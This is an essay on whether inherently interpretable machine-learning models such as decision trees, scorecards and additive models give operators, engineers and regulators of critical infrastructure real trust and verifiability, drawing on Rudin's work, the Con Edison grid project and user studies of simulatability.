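# Do inherently explainable models deliver trust and verifiability in critical infrastructure?

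## What inherently explainable models are and what is claimed for them

An inherently explainable model is a machine-learning model that a person can follow by reading the model itself. Examples include a short decision tree and a scorecard that a doctor can add up on paper. A neural network with millions of weights cannot be read this way, and researchers call it a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers both functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions whose owners keep them secret. Publishing a function ends the secrecy but does not reduce the complexity, which inherently explainable models are supposed to avoid.

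Some researchers, with some encouragement from European legislation, want inherently explainable models wherever AI helps to run critical infrastructure. These are systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and nuclear plants. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) study power grids, railways and air traffic control in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They call decisions there critical because the networks underpin safety, health and economic stability. For example, one congested power line can start a cascade of failures that ends in a large blackout.

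AI is already used in these control rooms, but not yet widely. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, one of the first such tools used in the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). It proposes actions to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours, and staff decide which to take and do the switching themselves. Two government agencies, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, offer guidance for owners of such plant in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The risks it lists include that a model of a process may drift over time and that safety processes may be bypassed.

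### Who reads the model

At least four kinds of people might want to read a model used in a control room. The operator supervises the system in real time and can accept or override the model's output. The engineer builds or audits the model without having to respond in real time. The regulator decides whether the organisation may use the model at all, and the accident investigator reconstructs a single decision after an accident.

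In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They sort the people around a system into six roles. Engineers are "creators", who want to understand the system to improve it. Regulators and investigators are both "examiners", though a safety tester looks at outputs the system might produce and a forensic investigator looks at outputs it did produce. A control-room operator usually fills two roles at once, because the same person receives the output and makes the decision.

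They expect a model's creators to benefit from seeing inside it. For the people who work with the system day to day, they put an explanation of the output first, and think the internals matter if operators need them to query the system well. This is a more limited benefit than advocates of readable models would like. Their argument is weak evidence because it rests on imagined scenarios such as loan applications and bail hearings, none of them set in a control room. It is still a good reason to consider creators and operators separately when a model is described as readable.

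### The main families

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for the domain, that make it easier for people to understand. An algorithm then looks for the model that best fits the data within those constraints. For a decision tree, it minimises

(average error on the training data) + C × (number of leaves)

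where a leaf is an end point of the tree and C sets the price of size. With C at 0.01, another leaf earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The result may look like something an expert jotted down, but an algorithm learned it from data.

A *linear model* multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products, and it is *sparse* if most of the weights are zero. A *scorecard* is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues give one for sleep apnoea: 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more at 40, and minus 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point goes for a test. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she goes for a test. Without hypertension she would score −2 and would not need one.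 The doctor can work this out without a computer and see what would have changed the result.

A *decision tree* asks a series of questions, each answer selecting the next branch, until a leaf gives the output. A *rule list* is a run of if-then-else statements in a fixed order, where the first condition that holds decides the matter. Every rule list is also a tree, a one-sided one. A *generalised additive model* keeps the adding-up of a linear model but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

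g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed transformation that puts it on a suitable scale, β₀ is a constant, and each f is the contribution of one input. A reader can plot each f separately to see, for example, how the risk of diabetes changes with blood glucose.

Trees and rule lists handle interactions well, where the effect of one input depends on another. Linear models and scorecards do not, and additive models can include only a few pairwise interactions. All of these models work best on tables in which each column is meaningful by itself. Rudin and colleagues class time series, along with images and text, as raw data, for which they recommend specially structured neural networks or reasoning from similar past cases. Much of the data reaching a control room is time series, so someone has to reduce the sensor streams to a few named variables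 before a short tree can use them.

### An invented example

A decision tree could recommend what to do with a transformer, the device that steps voltage up or down between parts of a grid. This example, including its thresholds, is invented.

- If load is at or below 100% of rating, keep the load.
- Otherwise, if oil temperature is above 95 °C, transfer load.
- Otherwise, if the overload is expected to last more than 2 hours, transfer load.
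- Otherwise, keep the load.

The tree has three questions and four leaves. It is also a rule list, because each question has an answer that leads directly to an output. With load at 110%, oil at 88 °C and an overload expected to last three hours, the output is "transfer". If the overload is expected to last only ninety minutes, the output is "keep". Oil temperature matters only once the load exceeds the rating, an interaction that would be hard to express in a plain scorecard.

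### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

The main alternative to an inherently explainable model is to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate account of what the model did, produced afterwards. LIME, a common tool, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. SHAP quantifies each variable's contribution to one output. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the result.

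Suppose a neural network made the transformer decision. One of these tools might show that high oil temperature pushed the output towards "transfer". That could be true and useful, but it is an estimate of what the network computed, whereas the path through the tree (load above rating, oil above 95 °C, transfer) is the computation itself. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary, and that one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models instead.

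Control rooms have always relied on people's explanations of their decisions, but these may be post hoc, as explanations of neural networks can be. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the process by which people make a decision may be distinct from the process by which they explain it.

### One word for several properties

Lipton objects more broadly that researchers use "interpretability" for different things without saying which. He separates three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training method. For linear models, for example, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.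 Lipton treats post-hoc explanation separately, as information that need not reveal how the model works.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though anyone could follow a single path. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent but not simulatable. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age or infancy.

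He concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. This argument is conceptual and isn't backed by an experiment on readers, but it is hard to dispute. It is why the word *short* matters in "short decision tree". The transformer tree easily counts as simulatable. It is less clearly decomposable than it looks, because "expected to last more than 2 hours" is a forecast that may come from a model nobody can read.

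### What advocates claim

Recent papers on infrastructure call for openness to varying degrees. *Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper on wastewater treatment from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the company Veas Selvkost, states that AI in critical infrastructure brings "requirements for explainability and interpretability" and argues that explanations need to drive user action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues offer a framework for power, rail and air traffic that "prioritizes transparency, trust, and accountability", and they expect it to improve social and technical performance.

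Neither of these is a demand for readable models. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write about AI assistance in general, and their own case study, GridOptions, is not a decision tree. It searches for plans that balance objectives differently and shows them side by side with their advantages and disadvantages. The hope is that comparing options will keep operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. If that works, the display delivers part of what advocates promise from readable models.

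The fullest version of the argument comes from the control of heating and lighting. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write, "A facility manager who cannot understand a control decision cannot override it confidently". They add that the manager also cannot explain the decision to the building's owner or trust the system enough to leave it running unsupervised. They regard post-hoc explanations as approximations and prefer simpler control policies where possible. They draw on experience from two ongoing Austrian projects, and acknowledge that they followed no formal empirical method and that they extend their lessons to water treatment and energy grids by analogy. They also note that true safety-critical failures are rare in buildings. A bad control decision there mostly wastes energy, reduces comfort or causes some wear on the equipment.

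Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute that doesn't focus on a particular sector. They argue that developers should prefer inherently interpretable models whenever performance allows, and that the benefits for users who can judge an explanation include "decision verification" and "trust calibration".

Assembled from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

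1. A person can read the model.
2. So the operator understands it.
3. So the operator can check its recommendations.
4. So the operator's trust is calibrated: the operator relies on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.
5. So others can hold the operator accountable for the result.

Each step in the argument from readability to accountability needs its own evidence, because each depends on different things. A model's readability depends on its form, while an operator's understanding of it depends on their training and on how much attention they can spare during the shift. To check a recommendation, the operator also needs time and some knowledge of the state of the plant. Calibrated trust is a pattern across many decisions, and it can be observed only if the model is sometimes wrong. Accountability depends on employers, regulators and courts as much as on anyone in the control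 room.

### Checking, verifying and trusting

The phrase "decision verification" conflates two tasks. An operator *checks a recommendation* during operation by judging whether that one output is right. An engineer *verifies a model* before it goes into service, or between uses, by demonstrating that it meets a stated requirement for all inputs in a given range.

Suppose the transformer tree must never recommend keeping the load when load is above rating and oil is above 95 °C. An engineer can confirm this for every such combination of inputs by reading the tree's first two lines. Now suppose the tree recommends "keep" with oil at 90 °C and the overload expected to last ninety minutes. That is the correct output for those inputs, but the operator has just heard by phone that the repair crew is running late and the overload will last four hours. The recommendation is therefore wrong, and without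 the call, neither the engineer's check nor rereading the tree would have revealed the error. The tree does let the operator see where the new duration affects the recommendation.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates two uses of explainability in its guidance on AI. It places "AI operational explainability" under human factors, and explainability for development and for analysis after operations under AI assurance.

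People do not always need to understand a model to check its decisions. Rudin and colleagues advocate interpretable models, but they think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or modify a decision afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart. Grid engineers already use simulators, so an operator can check a proposed switching action by running it through one, whatever kind of model proposed it.

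The term "trust" is similarly ambiguous. Zech and colleagues worry that an operator who distrusts a system will disable it, so for them trust largely means leaving it on, whereas calibrated trust would sometimes mean switching it off. Rudin and colleagues write that readable models permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may just as well lead to distrust.

Lipton lists other meanings of trust. If trust is confidence that a model performs well, a record of accuracy should be enough, and readability adds nothing. If trust means being comfortable handing over control, it depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by handing over control to a model that errs only where people would too, but a model that errs on cases people find easy needs a supervisor. This last sense fits a control room best, but it is demanding because the operator has to know where the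 model is weak.

Experts may also not use a readable model in the way the argument assumes. Ramachandram and colleagues cite 2023 research by Han and colleagues in which laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already believed. An operator who judged explanations as these experts did would trust a readable model more if it shared the operator's mistakes.

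Accountability means being identifiable as responsible for a decision, able to give reasons for it and liable to consequences. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that human operators in air traffic management already bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, and Zech and colleagues say that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort. Legal requirements aside, these people are answerable whether or not the model is readable. A readable model might make the burden fairer by giving them better reasons to offer. Even then, a path through the transformer tree shows only why the model made its recommendation, and an investigator will also want to know why the operator accepted it.

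## What engineers learn by reading a model

Engineers are better placed than anyone else around a control room to benefit from a readable model. They have days to study it, can compare it with the data behind it, and can change it if they dislike what they find. If reading a model doesn't help them, it is unlikely to help an operator who has two minutes to decide.

### The case for reading

Rudin argues that a readable model is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is sometimes wrong. She adds that an explanation can reproduce nearly all of a black box's outputs and still misdescribe how the black box arrives at them.

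Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a significant weight, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, reply that COMPAS seems to depend on age along a curve. A linear model can't fit that curve, so a variable correlated with age, such as race, can seem to explain the part of the age effect that the model misses. Once they allowed for the curve, they found no evidence for ProPublica's claim. The case shows how an explanation can point to the wrong variable, though it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. An engineer using a neural network for power transformers could make the same mistake. If hot weather and hot oil usually occur together, a post-hoc tool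 might pick out the weather when the network was using the oil temperature, and the engineer would check the wrong sensor.

Other explanations are accurate but tell the engineer very little. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one marking the evidence for "husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical. They show which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it. When something goes wrong, the engineer has to troubleshoot the explanation as well as the black box.

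Reading a model also shows what it leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. With a readable model, they could see that the variable was missing. Similarly, anyone who reads the transformer tree can see that it leaves out the transformer's age and can decide whether that matters.

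She also considers errors in the inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, typed in by hand. If 1% are mistyped and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a survey is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. The argument partly applies to control rooms, because sensors fail and drift.

None of this proves that engineers with a readable model find more faults than engineers with a black box and a good set of tests. Rudin herself accepts that post-hoc explanations sometimes work. She describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicated the type of x-ray machine, and writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. To judge how much more engineers learn by reading a model, it helps to look at a project in which they did so.

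### The New York City grid

In the late 1990s Con Edison, New York's power company, suspected that it could use its old records to predict failures. It began testing the idea with Columbia University in 2004. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the result. The project is the best-documented case of Rudin's argument applied to critical infrastructure, and she says this line of work led her to interpretable models.

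The team predicted failures of *feeders*, the cables that carry power at 13,000 or 27,000 volts from substations towards customers. New York has over 1,000 of them. The network can lose two without interrupting service, but the remaining feeders then carry more load and become more likely to fail. Past a certain point, the whole network has to shut down. The team also ranked the parts of feeders, including about 150,000 cable sections and as many joints. A separate model ranked manholes by risk of fire, explosion or serious smoke.

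Each ranking came from the score that a linear model gave each component:

f(x) = β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + … + βₙhₙ(x)

Here h₁(x) might be the component's age, h₂(x) its number of past failures, and h₃(x) might equal 1 if a particular manufacturer made it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm chooses the weights β, and the components with the highest scores go to the top of the list. For manholes, the team trained the algorithm on facts from before a cut-off date and failures from the year after it, so that it learned to predict future failures.

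Because a company can repair only the top of such a list, mistakes there matter most. The manhole model therefore used an algorithm called the P-Norm Push, which minimises

Σₖ ( Σᵢ exp(−[f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)]) )ᵖ

where i runs over components that failed and k over components that did not. The inner sum is large when a sound component k scores higher than components that failed. Raising it to a high power p makes the worst such mistakes dominate the total, and these are the sound components nearest the top of the list.

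The rankings worked reasonably well. By 2008, more than 60% of feeder failures occurred among the 15% of feeders that the model ranked as most at risk, up from less than 30% in 2005. The team also ran a blind test on manholes in the Bronx, predicting serious events in 2009 from records that stopped before that year. The riskiest tenth of the list contained 8 of the 18 manholes that had a serious event, while a random tenth would contain about two. With only 18 events, the exact percentage means little, but before the project many Con Edison engineers did not think anyone could predict manhole events at all.

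Most of the work went into the data. Con Edison had cable records going back more than a century, inspection reports, and "trouble tickets", the shorthand notes that dispatchers type when something goes wrong. The dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 different ways. The team's first attempt to match cables to the manholes they entered succeeded for only about half of the cable records. Correcting spellings and location codes, and choosing the nearest manhole where several were possible, raised the share to about three-quarters. A chart of cable lengths then showed that about 5% of the matched cables were too long to be real, and the team used these to find more errors.

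Some of the errors would have made a model useless in practice without lowering its test score. Different databases recorded times in different time zones, so some consequences of a failure appeared to precede it, and the models learned to make perfect predictions by detecting those consequences. Neutral cables, which carry no current, were also misleading. Con Edison often installed more of them after a serious event, so a manhole with many neutral cables had probably had trouble in the past but would not necessarily have more. The team therefore left neutral cables out.

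### What the project supports

Looking back in 2018, Rudin wrote that algorithms run on a fixed version of the New York data were "at most 1% different in performance". She says that being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements, and that the most accurate predictors were sparse models with meaningful inputs. If so, engineers who can read their model end up with a more accurate one, contrary to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

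The 1% figure is hard to interpret because Rudin doesn't say which measure of performance she means, and the choice matters a great deal for rare events. In the Bronx test, a model that labelled all 27,212 manholes safe would have been right 99.9% of the time and prevented no failures. A model that found every dangerous manhole could have scored within 1% of that model. The team mostly judged its rankings by how near the top the failures came, and a 1% difference on a measure like that would be more reassuring.

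The 2012 paper doesn't contain the 1% comparison either. It makes a similar claim without numbers, that "any reasonable algorithm will perform well" with well-constructed data and that no algorithm can make up for badly constructed data. The group had tried several algorithms. *Ranking electrical feeders of the New York power grid* (Gross, Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues, 2009) used scores from support vector machines and from two boosting methods, which combine many weak rankings into one strong one.

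It is less clear that the models' readability produced the gains. Nobody repeated the project with a neural network and the same experts cleaning the data. Several of the discoveries came from looking at the data or the outputs rather than the weights. The team found the bad matches by charting cable lengths, and found other errors by studying components that ranked suspiciously high. The team could have done both with a black box. The paper doesn't say whether anyone found the time-zone errors by reading the weights or by becoming suspicious of a perfect score.

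One of the project's most useful findings came from comparing feeders, not from a predictive model. Con Edison used to test feeders by applying a high direct-current voltage, so that weak spots would fail under controlled conditions. The team found that tested feeders did no better than equally weak ones the company had left untested, and Con Edison then changed the test.

The feeder model was also less readable than Rudin's description suggests. It was linear, which makes it far more transparent than a neural network, but it used about 300 inputs. The algorithm penalised large weights, which usually leaves most weights small rather than zero, so the model was probably not sparse. To see what mattered, the team added up the weights within each category of input and charted the totals. This is a sensible way to summarise 300 weights, but positive and negative weights in the same category cancel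 out.

The project is strong evidence for using inputs that mean something to the people who maintain the equipment. Con Edison's engineers could object to an input or suggest another because they knew what the inputs referred to. The team also built a tool that Con Edison called a "report card", which collected everything known about one manhole along with the reasons for its rank. Before that, studying a single manhole took days and the result was incomplete. The engineers who maintained the grid benefited from this readability.

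### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known fault found by reading a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

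Doctors knew that this was wrong as medical advice, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Because of the danger, hospitals often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The model therefore linked asthma to a lower risk that was actually due to the treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low.

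The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had learned from the same data and so had probably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* with a generalised additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. The model showed the asthma effect as a separate term, which an expert could remove or redraw without changing the rest. It was also about as accurate as a random forest, an opaque method that averages many decision trees. Both scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the model always ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived.

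This is good evidence for reading models. A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the fault, because those patients had received the same treatment, so inspecting the model has a clear advantage over only measuring its accuracy. But the readable rule didn't explain the cause. The readers had to know that asthma is dangerous and then work out that intensive care explained the result. If the rule had concerned a blood measurement that nobody had an opinion about, they would probably have missed the fault.

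Power companies have the same problem with transformers. Rudin and colleagues report that Con Edison monitors its transformers closely and replaces them at any sign of impending trouble. Many of the most vulnerable ones therefore never fail, and nobody can tell whether they would have. Suppose a model learns from these records that a certain gas dissolved in the oil is associated with a low risk of failure. The true reason might be that engineers replace a transformer as soon as they detect the gas. If the company then relied on the model and stopped replacing those transformers, it would repeat the asthma mistake. An engineer who saw a negative weight on that gas would have a good chance of catching the error, because engineers know what the gas means.

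### The cost in accuracy

Engineers can find faults in a readable model, but it may still be a bad choice if it is much less accurate than the alternative. Many researchers assume that readable models are. Rudin points out that a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, has no scale on either axis and is not based on any data.

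Rudin's own evidence is mainly cases. As an alternative to COMPAS, she offers a rule list learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that an additive model that needed no such explanation performed just as well. She writes that some high-stakes problems may require a complete black box, but that she has not yet encountered one.

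There is also a theoretical reason why a simpler model need not do worse on new cases. Rudin and Carlson present it as the Occam's razor bound. Suppose that an algorithm picks one model from a set of |F| candidates after seeing n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (log |F| + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With 10,000 examples, a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.03. A model that is wrong on 5% of the training data will then very likely be wrong on at most about 8% of new cases. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, the term rises to about 0.11, so the guarantee is much weaker. There are fewer simple models, so their performance on the training data is a better guide to their performance in use.

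This is an upper limit, and a complicated model often does much better. The bound also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. In New York, repairs, new equipment and the seasons changed the patterns of failure so quickly that the team replaced its feeder model every four hours.

On tables with meaningful columns, recent comparisons largely support Rudin but don't settle the matter. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) described a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the earlier methods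 tested, including carefully tuned boosted trees. Rudin's claim was about the black boxes of 2018, which have since improved, so anyone who claims today that a readable model sacrifices no accuracy has to repeat the comparison with the newer ones.

The claim also applies only to some kinds of data. Rudin and Carlson say that most methods perform alike when each input is meaningful by itself, such as age or blood pressure. For raw data such as time series, they suggest that a neural network may be better. If reducing a control room's time series to a few meaningful quantities loses accuracy, comparing models that all use those quantities won't reveal the loss.

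### Security assessment

The New York project helped a company decide what to repair. Control room operators need faster predictions for *security assessment*, which means predicting whether the grid in its present state would survive the sudden loss of a line or a generator. Simulating every possible loss in real time takes too long, so engineers simulate many beforehand and train a model on the results.

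Engineers have long used decision trees to assess whether a grid is secure. Sun, Likhate and colleagues (2007), in *An Online Dynamic Security Assessment Scheme Using Phasor Measurements and Decision Trees*, built trees from simulations in advance and applied them to live measurements of the grid. They tested the method on the system of Entergy, an American utility. If a tree classifies the grid as insecure because the flow on one line is above a threshold, engineers can see from the path through the tree that reducing that flow might help.

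Rudin's strongest argument has less force for this task. In New York, interpretation was useful because the records were full of errors, and the project team contrasts its work with power engineering studies whose data come entirely from simulation. Simulated data don't contain misspellings of "service box" or confused time zones. A simulator can model the grid wrongly, and a readable tree might help an engineer notice that, but there is much less to repair. Small differences in accuracy also matter more. If a control room runs an assessment every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a model that is one percentage point less accurate gives about three more wrong answers daily. Most of these might be false alarms, which waste money and patience, but even one missed danger might lead to a blackout.

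For this reason, a grid operator can't choose a model based on a general finding about accuracy on tabular data. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. A utility could demand this comparison from its suppliers today. The results would be specific to its own grid and would show whether the supplier had tried an interpretable model at all.

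### Many good models

Why should an accurate and readable model exist in the first place? Rudin doesn't assume that nature is simple. Her argument is about what she calls the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the best achievable:

{ f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

where F is the set of models under consideration and ε is a small allowance, say one percentage point. A limited amount of data often can't distinguish between many different models, and this makes the set large. A large and varied set is then likely to include some model that a person can read. She offers as a sign of this that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. But she claims only that such a set *probably* contains a readable model, and how large it is has to be established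 for each dataset.

The same argument raises a difficulty for anyone who reads a model to learn about the equipment. The invented transformer tree transfers load if the transformer is overloaded and its oil is above 95 °C. Suppose that in the company's records, overloaded transformers reached that temperature almost only on days when the air was above 30 °C. A tree that tested the air temperature instead would make nearly the same predictions on those records and be just as easy to read. But if a cooling pump failed on an overloaded transformer in January, the original tree would transfer the load once the oil passed 95 °C, while the other would go on to its next test and might well leave the load in place.

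An engineer who sees both trees will readily choose the first. Rudin makes this point in reply to the objection that such algorithms are unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can produce a completely different model. She considers the instability potentially useful, because experts can choose among the good models the one that makes sense to them. I think this is the right way to use a Rashomon set, but somebody has to produce the alternatives. An engineer who sees only the second tree may well conclude that air temperature is what matters, and nothing in the tree would correct that mistake.

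Additive models have this problem in practice. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared additive models trained on the same data with different algorithms. The models were often equally accurate, yet their curves could differ and even contradict each other. Models that used very few inputs sometimes missed patterns that affected small groups. Caruana, who had used the pneumonia data to argue for additive models, co-wrote the paper. It did not reject them, and judged those built from small trees the most trustworthy. A curve shows exactly how one model uses an input, but is much weaker evidence of how the input affects the outcome. An engineer who wants to learn about the equipment should train several models and see which curves persist.

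### Inputs that nobody can read

A model's form can be readable even when its inputs are not. The New York feeder model had an input called "load pocket weight", a score experts devised to combine open switches, blown fuses, transformers that had stopped reporting and other signs of trouble. Another input was the ranking of the feeder's cable sections, which came from a separate machine-learning model. An engineer who sees that this ranking has a large weight must still examine the other model to understand the ranking.

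There can be a trade-off between how readable a model's inputs are and how accurate it is. The team summarised its measurements over various periods, such as 15 or 45 days, and sometimes combined recent data with data from the same season in earlier years. The resulting inputs may predict failures well, but they are hard to picture. Rudin argues that experts in the field should help construct the inputs as well as the model. That is reasonable, though it means much of the work of making a model readable has to happen before any algorithm runs. She acknowledges this effort and thinks it is worthwhile when decisions are important.

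### When data scientists misread

All of this assumes that engineers read their models correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested this with data scientists. They watched 11 explore a dataset planted with common faults, using either a readable additive model or the post-hoc tool SHAP, and then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, summarise the study as showing that data scientists misused the tools and trusted them too much.

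This is a problem for both sides, because one of the two tools showed the actual workings of a readable model, and people still misread its faithful charts. The participants were the kind of people who build such models for a living. They were not power engineers studying equipment they had maintained for years, who might have spotted an implausible curve sooner. Rudin complains that universities now train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build an interpretable model. Better training might well help, but it would have to be provided along with the model.

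Working together may help too. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, one of whom worked on oil pumps and power grids. They found that people in different roles often interpret a model by comparing their understanding of it. The New York team similarly combined the data scientists' knowledge of the algorithm with the Con Edison engineers' knowledge of the cables.

### What reached the control room

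Con Edison's operators also used the project's results, through a program in the company's main control centres. When a feeder fails, the program shows which of the remaining feeders are most likely to fail next. During an emergency in the summer of 2008, with four feeders out, it highlighted in red the ones most at risk. Other parts of the program estimate which further failures would have the worst consequences, so operators can concentrate on feeders that are both likely to fail and dangerous to lose.

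Rudin and colleagues write that transparency lets managers understand the model "and thus trust" it, but they report no test of this, or of whether operators noticed when the ranking was wrong. The operators did not need to read the model to use the display. A new model came every four hours, so the weights an operator studied at the start of a long shift would have been out of date before it ended. The engineers may have improved the operators' ranking by reading the model, but this did not give the operators a way to tell when to disregard the ranking.

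## Whether people can work out what a simple model will do

Con Edison's operators could use a ranking without reading the model behind it. The argument for readable models, however, depends on operators understanding the model. The least demanding test of that understanding is simulatability, which is whether a person can work out the model's output for a given input. Someone who has the model and the readings but still gets the output wrong can hardly use the model to check a recommendation. The test is easy to run. Researchers show people a model and an input, hide the output, and count the correct answers.

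### A thousand people and three models

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave this test to 1,000 people recruited online. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes. The researchers invented the data and labelled the inputs a, b, c and so on, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

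People got the decision tree as a flow chart and the logistic regression as a worksheet, which took more calculation than reading. They multiplied each input by its weight, wrote down the products, added them up and typed a formula into a search engine to get the final number. The neural network used the same worksheet for every node, with a page for each layer.

A second question changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. People could see their earlier working but had no boxes for redoing it. Half the correct answers were "yes", and the small change altered the output half the time, so someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

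| Correct answers out of 930 | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with decision trees on every measure, by far more than chance would explain. Logistic regression clearly beat the neural network only on the changed input, where people using the network did no better than guessing.

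This supports the usual ranking of the three models, but nearly a quarter of people got the tree's answer wrong even though they could see the tree. Advocates of readable models can fairly reply that the researchers put no limit on the depth of their trees, and that one tree they show has an answer that takes ten questions to reach. The logistic regression also had weights such as −0.26, which are much harder to work with than a scorecard's whole numbers, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some people never understood the worksheet.

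### Counting operations

They also wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to any kind of model, and chose the number of elementary operations a computer performs to get from input to output. In a tree, each question takes three: fetching the input, checking whether this is an end point, and making the comparison. Their examples give 17 operations for an answer five questions deep and 32 for one ten questions deep, which fits

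operations = 3 × (number of questions) + 2

The longest path through the transformer tree has three questions and so takes 11 operations.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would take longer and give fewer correct answers as the number of operations rose. People did take longer, on each of the two questions and on both combined. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees, perhaps because the other two models covered a narrower range of operation counts.

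People consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some neural-network calculations took over half an hour. The experiment didn't include trees or logistic regressions of that size, because they might not have fitted on the screen, so it can't show whether people failed because the model was large or because it was a neural network. The number of operations is also a crude measure of human effort, since comparing 88 with 95 and multiplying −218 by 0.2 each count as one operation.

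### What slows readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes six experiments that varied the size of one kind of model, the decision set, which is a collection of if-then rules. The rules recommended food or medicine for aliens, again so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, say whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or say whether their answer would change if one observation changed.

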